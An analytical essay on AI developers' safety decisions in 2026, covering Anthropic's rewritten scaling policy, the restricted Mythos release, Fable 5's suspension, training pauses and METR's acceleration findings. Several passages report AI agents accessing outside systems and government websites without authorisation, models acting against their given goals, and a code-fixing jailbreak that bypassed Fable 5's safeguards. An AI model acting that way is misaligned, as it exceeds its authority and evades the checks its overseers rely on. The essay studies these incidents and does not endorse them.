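| Some rivals, all of which can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
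| Some rivals, at least one of which cannot | Nothing about delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell | To use its best judgement |

Anthropic's rule ties the duty to delay to having a lead. Like the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, it assumes that a leading developer can be cautious without falling behind. A developer that waits in a close race loses its place and, in Anthropic's view, its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Under the rule, a capability windfall at Anthropic makes the company more cautious, a rival's windfall can release it from the duty to delay, and new funding has no direct effect.

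Delaying a release also shortens the lead on which the duty to delay depends, so the rule is most useful for safety problems that can be solved quickly. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead, its rivals do not slow down, and it regards a lead of less than two months as insignificant. It can then delay for three months before the duty lapses. The rule works as intended if the safety argument takes two months to assemble. If it takes six, the duty lapses halfway through, and Anthropic may release a model whose safety it still can't demonstrate.

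The rule applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead, so doubt about rivals weakens the duty further. Developers can easily overestimate each other, as OpenAI seems to have done when it rushed out ChatGPT. Anthropic's incentives also conflict, because it gains from telling investors that it is far ahead and from telling its own safety reviewers that it may not be.

Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a model counts as highly capable. In its first Risk Report, which assesses all its released models together, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. That is a criticism of Anthropic's argument, not a finding that the risk was high, but whether the duty to delay applies will depend on similar arguments.

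### The dispute over the old pause commitment

Until February, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk acceptable. Its new policy does not include that promise. Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer pauses to improve its precautions while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

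Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its precautions if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent precautions. The bigger change is that Anthropic now starts with lighter requirements and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it started with strict requirements for future models and could relax them if rivals were careless. As a result, the strict requirements no longer apply by default when nobody knows what rivals are doing.

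Anthropic kept the precautions it already used. It still commits, whatever its rivals do, to its existing safeguards against its models helping people make chemical and biological weapons. It dropped promises about more capable models, including a promise to protect them from theft by the best-equipped governments. It now only recommends that protection as a measure for the whole industry.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and accepted significant responsibility for the change. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the old policy's higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to do this alone,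 because some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. The old rules also gave staff a reason to avoid concluding that a model was dangerous, because that conclusion would have had such serious consequences.

He regarded the promises on competitors as a signal of Anthropic's intentions, with little upside or downside. He also thought that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. If so, a developer can use its lead to persuade others to slow down as well as to slow down itself, and it loses some of that influence if it gives up the lead early.

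Critics objected both to the change and to how Anthropic had described the old policy. Some people had understood the old policy as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". He also pointed out that Anthropic, in the new policy, describes its recommendations for the industry as what it would take to keep everyone safe, so if it does less than it recommends, it is doing too little by its own account.

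Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They had never thought the company was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to explain any decision to go ahead that rests partly on what rivals are doing. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve a report if that reasoning plays a major part, though Anthropic still largely judges its own work.

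Much of the disagreement is about how rivals would respond if one company paused. Karnofsky expected some of them to speed up, or at least to use the pause to raise money and recruit. In Gan's model, the other labs slow down when one does, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, a large benefit if the model is roughly right. But Gan's labs slow down partly because each fears destroying its own profits. A company that doesn't believe in the danger wouldn't have that reason to slow down, and Karnofsky seems to have had such companies in mind.

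### Whether the money changed the policy

Anthropic announced the round twelve days before the policy took effect, which is much too short a time to write such a policy. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the framework as his main job, had been pushing for the change and wished it had come much sooner. The February money therefore did not prompt the new policy, but the prospect of it could have influenced the discussions, since the company was presumably talking to investors at the same time.

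In February 2026, Anthropic dropped commitments it had made in 2023, even though it had more money than ever. If spare cash makes developers more careful, one might expect the opposite. Anthropic's stated reason was that it would fall behind, and $30 billion does little to prevent that when rivals can raise similar sums. One reader of Karnofsky's essay suspected a financial motive, since Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich if the company went public. That gives them a reason to dislike long pauses, but they already had that reason before February 2026, so it can't explain why the policy changed then.

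The date has another possible explanation. According to the Mythos system card, quoted in *joanv's shortform*, Anthropic gave staff an early version of the model on 24 February, after reviewing whether it behaved as intended. The new policy took effect the same day, and joanv asked whether this was a coincidence. The suspicion is reasonable, because the new policy removed the old policy's lower threshold, which covered a model that could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a full case that it had made the risks acceptable.

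But a company that wanted to exploit a new lead would be unlikely to write a rule requiring developers in the lead to delay, unless it was confident the rule would not apply for some time. Anthropic would also have known for weeks or months that a strong model was in training, so the shared date is weak evidence. It may have wanted the policy in force before staff used the model, either because it cared about following its own rules or because it wanted easier ones.

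Two other events in February also make it hard to separate causes. The president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic later listed both in its prospectus, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Amodei says the company's stance in this conflict could have seriously damaged its future. Anthropic was willing to risk losing business within weeks of a huge funding round, which fits the idea that money makes it easier for a company to act on its principles. But a dispute with one customer is weak evidence about its appetite for risky releases.

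### Mythos for a few dozen organisations

Anthropic's main claim was that Mythos could find weaknesses in software far better than earlier models. Amodei said it had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and thousands more inside private companies. Such a model helps whoever uses it first, because the software's owner can repair the same flaw that a criminal could use to break in.

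Anthropic therefore offered Mythos to a limited set of partners working on cyber defence. *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*, a May 2026 opinion column by Parmy Olson in Mint, put the number at a few dozen organisations. Anthropic's staff could also use Mythos. The aim was to give defenders a head start before similar models became common.

The new policy doesn't seem to have required Anthropic to restrict the model. Its table of dangerous capabilities covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not attacks on computers, which the old policy had listed only as something to assess. Because no written rule required the restriction, it is better evidence of Anthropic's appetite for risk than an automatically triggered safeguard would be. For the same reason, it did not test the rule about leads, even though Anthropic was ahead and did delay.

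Anthropic was strict about who could use Mythos, but apparently careless, or at least relaxed, about a reporting duty it had written for itself a few weeks earlier. The policy requires it to publish a discussion of risk within 30 days of deciding that a model used internally poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. If it decided this about Mythos on 24 February, the deadline was 26 March, before it had announced the model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that it broke the rule "under most plausible readings". But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the decision, and outsiders don't know when it did.

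### Caution, scarce chips and commercial advantage

A shortage of chips could also have kept Anthropic from releasing Mythos to the public. Large models are expensive and slow to run, and Anthropic's customers already wanted more computing power than it had planned for. Some observers suspected at the time that concern about hacking was not the main reason for the delay.

Scarcity explains why the model had few users, but not why they all worked on defence. Anthropic selected organisations by what they would do with the model rather than by what they would pay.

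Because chips were scarce, however, the restriction cost Anthropic less than it appears to have. If a set of chips can earn $1 billion a month running Anthropic's older models or $1.2 billion running Mythos, keeping Mythos from the public costs $200 million a month. If the chips would stand idle without Mythos, it costs the full $1.2 billion. Anthropic was probably much closer to the first case in the spring of 2026.

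Anthropic also had commercial reasons for restraint. A model that is too dangerous to sell attracts attention, a complaint OpenAI's critics had made about GPT-2. Offering early access also brings a company closer to large customers and governments, and Olson thought Mythos would help Amodei repair relations with Washington. Anthropic's engineers could use the model in their own work, while competitors could not easily study it. None of these advantages required keeping ordinary customers away for months, and in May Olson described Anthropic as racing to get the model ready for market. The advantages probably made waiting easier without being the reason for it.

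### What the delay cost

In a post of 21 October 2026, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He said that releasing them at once would have been "much more economically rational" and added, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

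According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei wrote this to defend himself against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a row over its leaked proposal for an AI law. Amodei listed nine choices that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. Calvin's competing list included the new policy and $500 billion of deals for computing power. Because Amodei chose his own examples, his list can't show how Anthropic usually weighs risk. Mowshowitz accepted that the sacrifices were real but thought that other considerations, not always visible to the public, had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases, though he didn't say whether Mythos was one of them.

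The claim about the lead is plausible but vague. There were 15 weeks between 24 February and 9 June, but some of that time would have passed anyway, because a developer normally tests and adjusts a model after its staff begin using it. If Anthropic would ordinarily have taken six weeks, the extra delay was nine weeks. Amodei didn't say how long the lead was, so we can't tell whether nine weeks is "a significant chunk" of it.

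It also matters whether he meant a lead in capability or in sales. A pause in training would slow a developer's progress, as precautions do in race models. A developer that restricts a release loses customers and revenue for a while, but it can keep training its next model, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos to help them. In November, Amodei's wording shifted towards the commercial sense. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its "commercial lead". Mythos is therefore good evidence that a leader will sell less to reduce danger, but weaker evidence that it will let a rival overtake it.

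Amodei says many companies secured their systems before models with similar skills became widely available. In early October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, the defenders who received Mythos in April had about six months before GLM-5.3 caught up. However, Anthropic itself ended part of that head start in June by releasing its own models to everyone.

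The money and the lead arrived in the same month, so it is unclear whether either explains the decision to withhold Mythos. Anthropic had also held back its first chatbot in 2022, soon after a funding round about a fiftieth the size of the one in February 2026. It was much richer when it withheld Mythos but acted much as it had before, so its appetite for risk may not have changed while its models became more dangerous. The episode does count against the house money effect, under which Anthropic would have been tempted to sell Mythos to everyone in April.

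### Fable 5 reaches the public

By 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, it had raised another $65 billion and begun the formal process of going public. From the dates alone, one might conclude that the first windfall made Anthropic careful and the second made it bold.

The flotation gave Anthropic a reason to hurry. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* pointed out a week later that it is hard to float a company at nearly $1 trillion when a key product isn't on the market. But Anthropic was already preparing a public version in May, and developers generally raise money to pay for releases they have planned. Competition may also have mattered. By June, Anthropic was arguing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find some of the same flaws, which would reduce the benefit of waiting.

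Amodei's explanation is that the safeguards were ready. The kind of protection changed as well as its strength. In April Anthropic relied mainly on choosing its users, but once anyone could sign up, it had to rely on blocking dangerous requests.

Stronger safeguards do not necessarily make a release safer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody at one of 50 vetted organisations misuses the model. Now suppose that 10 million people can use it, 100 of them want to attack someone's computers, and the new safeguards stop 95 of those 100. Five attackers get help, where previously there would almost certainly have been none. The wider release also helps millions of honest users, so it may still be worth making. But a developer that moves from a few dozen partners to the whole public has accepted more release risk unless its safeguards are extremely good.

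Such safeguards are hard to design because a model has to find a software flaw before it can fix it. Answering a request to repair a program can therefore reveal nearly the same information as answering a request to attack it. Blocking both kinds of request would make the model useless to the defenders it was meant to help.

### The June suspension

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Asianet Newsable, citing NBC News, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the directive with input from export control officials. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

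The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix its faults. The demonstration Anthropic saw turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said the order was probably a misunderstanding and worked to reverse it. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to a Reuters report on the prospectus, and Anthropic made the models available again.

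Anthropic switched the models off for those 18 or so days because the law required it to, and it objected while doing so, so the shutdown is not evidence that it had become more cautious. The order does not prove that the release was reckless either, because the published account of the jailbreak comes mostly from Anthropic, and a determined user can probably get round the safeguards of any current model. Anthropic's conduct before the order is more informative. Semafor says that Anthropic had brushed off White House concerns that people could circumvent Fable 5's guardrails. Semafor does not date those concerns, but if officials raised them before 9 June, Anthropic knowingly accepted a risk that its own government considered too high.

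During the suspension, a group of AI experts told the White House on Anthropic's behalf that Fable 5 was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Two months earlier, Anthropic had withheld Mythos because it was uniquely good at this. Both statements can be true, since rivals had improved and Fable 5 had safeguards that Mythos's partners did not need. But the argument for putting Fable 5 back on sale was the same one behind the competitor clauses, that a model adds little danger when people can get similar help elsewhere. Anthropic had more reason than ever to find this argument convincing, because its flotation was approaching and its newest product was switched off.

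## Paused training, withheld models and Anthropic's flotation, July to December 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its AI agents had accessed outside computer systems without permission, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These disclosures are the main rival explanation for the caution that followed, because they came while developers were gaining money and building stronger models.

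### OpenAI pauses training and withholds a model

OpenAI's revenue was growing that summer, and it was raising more money and, like Anthropic, preparing for a flotation. But on 18 August it paused some work on its models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, the higher of the two thresholds in its safety framework. Altman also said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against the goals people had given them.

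OpenAI released Astra in September, at first only to selected organisations, and kept its most advanced hacking functions from the public. The framework it had published in April 2025 required stronger safeguards for models rated Critical, so a developer with an unchanged appetite for risk would also have slowed down. But OpenAI was rewriting that framework in the same weeks, so the old text was only a weak constraint.

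OpenAI also risked losing staff. Its head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that, without a pause, more researchers would have left. A developer can't easily buy replacements for such people, so being rich does little to free it from their demands.

A second pause came in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. The company stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

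On 28 September OpenAI withheld an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls this a delay, though OpenAI had dropped its planned October release.

This is a clear change from 2024, when OpenAI fitted its tests of GPT-4o into the week before a fixed launch date. Withholding GPT-6.1 probably cost less than it seems, because customers could still buy GPT-6. The pause in training cost more, because it also delayed later models.

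OpenAI's finances don't explain the timing of its September pause. The company was already very rich in 2024 and 2025, when it cut its testing time from months to days, and the pause came almost immediately after the disclosure about government websites. Its money may have made the pause affordable. Political pressure may also have contributed, since OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 decision the day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington.

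By late October OpenAI planned to delay its flotation until 2027 to see how investors received Anthropic, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that isn't preparing a listing has less reason to rush out a product for investors. Pausing training and withholding a model could also lead a company to delay its listing, because both would make the listing harder to sell.

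### Google and Meta after the same summer

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September and restricted initial access to it, but then released models quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile response to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

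Google faced the same laws as OpenAI and, like OpenAI, had break-ins to explain. It also had a profitable business outside AI, so it could wait more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic. If spare money were enough to make a developer cautious, Google should have been the slowest of the three to release models. However, a count of releases is weak evidence of how well Google tested each model, and four small advances may carry less risk than one large one.

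Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down. These positions are compatible, because a company can hold back one faulty model and still oppose a rule that would restrain it when its models are sound. A delay on safety grounds is the opposite of what models of AI races predict for a developer trying to catch up, but safety is also the most flattering explanation a developer can give for a late model.

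### What Anthropic told investors

In August, Anthropic said its existing safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Within a month, its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
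|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | It publishes its prospectus, which discloses a delay in training |
| 5 November | METR reports on the speed of Anthropic's development |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Its shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes a second essay, which describes the delay and other measures |

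Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, the company wanted to better protect the model's weights (its parameters) and other intellectual property from theft before continuing.

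The disclosure appeared among the risk factors in the prospectus. Anthropic warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that accepted no similar limits, and that pauses could delay revenue. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335-page filing covered risks. Companies going public usually list every risk they can think of, so Anthropic's warning about delays does not show that it expected many. But the filing also said that Anthropic had already delayed a model, which is a past action rather than a possible risk.

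Delays matter to Anthropic because customers move quickly to new models. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, down from 145% in the second. If revenue kept growing 45% a quarter and the delay pushed all of that growth back six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay. That is a high estimate, because Anthropic's growth doesn't depend only on its next model.

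Anthropic could survive such a loss. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Most of this was an accounting loss on notes that convert into shares, because Anthropic had to record a larger liability for them as its value rose. The business brought in more cash than it spent.

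The company had also promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, about 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate. It owed that money even if a model was late, so, like OpenAI in 2025, it had to keep growing despite its wealth.

Public shareholders have little formal power to object to delays because, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run the company. A falling share price can still hurt the founders, since it reduces the value of their own shares and makes it harder to recruit staff or raise money.

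Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, and that it was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic was selling shares, so it had reason to describe those sacrifices as small. Amodei had reason to describe them as large when he wrote for the public a month later.

### METR measures Anthropic's speed

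Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei was calling for slower progress. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

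The estimate relies partly on an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores. By this index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it was very unsure of that share. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

METR acknowledged that the tasks in the index are easy to check, so the index may overstate how much more useful the models are, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these informal answers as very weak evidence.

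Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement of data they can't see.

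The finding changes how large a six-week delay looks. A year at twice the old speed produces two years' worth of progress at the old speed. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of that year, it would still finish with about 1.8 years' worth. At 1.3 times the old speed, the bottom of METR's range, the same delay would cancel half of the extra progress.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. Even if she is right, Anthropic's February promise to delay when it is clearly ahead probably didn't apply. The promise depends on clear evidence that no rival will soon have a similar model, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The autumn delay, like the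 restriction of Mythos, therefore seems to have been Anthropic's own choice.

### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law on the most capable AI models and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. Anthropic's measures worked differently from one another, though news reports often merged them into one pause.

| Measure | Main reason given | When it ends |
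|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January | To protect the model's weights and improve its alignment | When Anthropic is satisfied, in January at the earliest |
| New frontier models wait for general release | Systems for detecting misuse are not good enough | When those systems improve |
| A newly trained model that "advances the frontier" may not help to improve future models | To keep people in control as AI speeds up AI research | 14 days after training |

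Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" in so close a race. He said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic would use the time to build more secure computing systems, and that it was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved.

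Smaller-scale research continued. In a note to the essay, Amodei said this would let Anthropic recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. One of his measures, better security for weights, protects the public from anyone who might steal a dangerous model, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. A developer that cared only about its lead could sensibly delay to protect that property.

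The hold on general release is better evidence of concern for other people. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers, programs that try to recognise dangerous requests and answers, fell short of the standard it wanted for more capable models. Weak classifiers would mostly harm outsiders, while holding back the release would lose Anthropic sales. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also quotes Amodei saying that the company had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. If METR is right that AI drives most of Anthropic's acceleration, keeping a model from its researchers slows the company's progress as well as its sales.

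The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors without human involvement. During the wait, Anthropic may still use the new model for work on safety, security and alignment. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The wait matters more if new models arrive often. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, a 14-day rule would keep researchers on an older model a third of the time. If each new model made research 10% faster than the last, the rule would slow them by only about 3%. A 60-day rule would last longer than the gap between models, so researchers trying to improve capabilities would always be at least one model behind.

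### Whether this was caution after a windfall

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its flotation, the largest on record, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Profile puts the figure at $107.3 billion. Either amount was a windfall, even for a company that already had $131 billion. The essay appeared 11 days after the flotation, so the flotation might seem to have given Anthropic the freedom to slow down.

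But the prospectus disclosed the delay more than three weeks before the shares began trading, so the proceeds cannot have caused it. Anthropic could have been counting on the proceeds in advance, but its prospects were getting worse that autumn. Investors' estimates of its value had fallen from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by the time of the filing, and its growth had slowed. It chose to delay while it was rich but doing less well than expected, which is when the managers whom March and Shapira studied would have seen more reason to take risks.

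Anthropic was already very rich in August, when it said it didn't need a pause, so something other than money must have changed its position by October. Amodei's explanation in September was that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and METR's report gives some outside support to that claim. If he meant it, the company's limit on acceptable risk may have stayed the same while the risk grew. Money would still matter, because a company that had nearly run out of it could hardly have delayed its next model.

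A shortage of chips may also have meant that the delay set Anthropic back less than the six weeks of lost work would suggest. Anthropic expected the computing capacity it had rented from SpaceXAI to be complete in December, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month. Moving pretraining from November to January meant starting after all of that capacity was due, and Anthropic could use its existing chips to serve customers in the meantime. Nothing in Amodei's account indicates that this was a motive for the delay.

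Tech Trenches, a blog by a programmer who uses Anthropic's models, questions whether outsiders can know that a delay happened. Only Anthropic knew the original date in November, and it will decide for itself when its security is good enough. The blogger still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Going public thus made Anthropic's claim more credible.

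Outside evaluators could settle when pretraining began. Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and promised them access like that of its employees. Mowshowitz thinks the access falls short of that promise, partly because AI companies want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator could confirm the date without seeing many secrets, so Anthropic could allow at least that check.

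Another objection is that Anthropic kept selling new products. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. Investors could judge the company on these new models, while the delay affected one that would not earn anything for months. On 30 November Amodei described the hold on general release as recent. If it began after 9 November, Anthropic released the models it wanted for the flotation before becoming stricter.

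That order of events would fit a developer that could afford more caution once it had the money, one that arranged its schedule around the listing, or one whose next models were more dangerous. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing when Anthropic first found its classifiers inadequate. If it found this in October, it knew of the weakness when it released the November models, although the classifiers might still have been adequate for those.

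Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the six-week delay, though Tech Trenches takes it as a sign that the market did not see the delay as a drawback. Investors had been able to read about the delay since 26 October. On the day of the essay, MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, also added Anthropic to its global indexes, which forced funds that copy those indexes to buy the shares. The price had also been volatile, falling below the $83 offer price the week before.

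Even so, the rise weakens a common worry about flotations, that shareholders will punish every delay and so give executives a strong reason to avoid announcing one. Anthropic announced several measures at once and its shares finished the day higher, so a listed developer can evidently slow down without an immediate collapse in its share price. Anthropic has not yet tested whether investors would tolerate a delay that stopped it from releasing this quarter's products.

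### What Amodei counts as a cost

Amodei presents the delays as part of a pattern of choices that cost Anthropic money. According to Constantin, he said in October that Anthropic's biology safeguards were so strict that biologists joked about them, and that rivals used this against Anthropic when selling to customers. That cost continues after a release, unlike the cost of the wait for Mythos earlier in the year.

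His theory also gives Anthropic a reason not to fall behind. He argues that a careful company raises standards elsewhere because other developers copy the practices that attract staff and customers, and that it has more influence if it leads. He admits that leading also accelerates the whole field. On this view, Anthropic should give up enough of its lead to show that it is careful, but not so much that its rivals stop paying attention. A six-week delay fits that description fairly well when the gaps between developers are a few months.

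The law Amodei proposes would spread the burden across the leading developers. Critics see a commercial advantage in this. Tech Trenches points out that a company which has just raised $81 billion can bear government tests and long waiting periods much more easily than a poorer one trying to reach the frontier. A rich developer might therefore support stricter rules for commercial reasons, not because it wants less risk. But a mandatory wait would also hurt Anthropic more than a company with no advanced model to delay, and Amodei wants to leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

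Rivals could weaken the effect of Anthropic's restraint by carrying on as before. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down alone, the others slow down somewhat too. Google's releases in October and November show no obvious sign of this, although Google must have planned them well before Anthropic disclosed its delay.

### OpenAI's essay of the same day

Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which society could relax as safety methods improve. They also wanted developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before training models beyond each successive level of capability. Tech Trenches notes that the proposal includes no numerical limit, timetable or enforcement body.

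According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, OpenAI said in the essay that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". It also said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman separately said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

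OpenAI proposes that every developer accept the same standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes its argument that otherwise those "who exercise greater caution" end up at a disadvantage. Both OpenAI and Anthropic thus describe losing ground to rivals as the main drawback of slowing down, even though each has far more money than it had when it released models faster. They may be emphasising rivals because it supports their case for regulation, but the claim is consistent with OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025.

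OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, despite the commercial sensitivity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models. Publishing it would let rivals estimate how far ahead or behind they are. The race models of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that such knowledge is dangerous when competitors are close, and Amodei estimates that American developers are only a few months apart.
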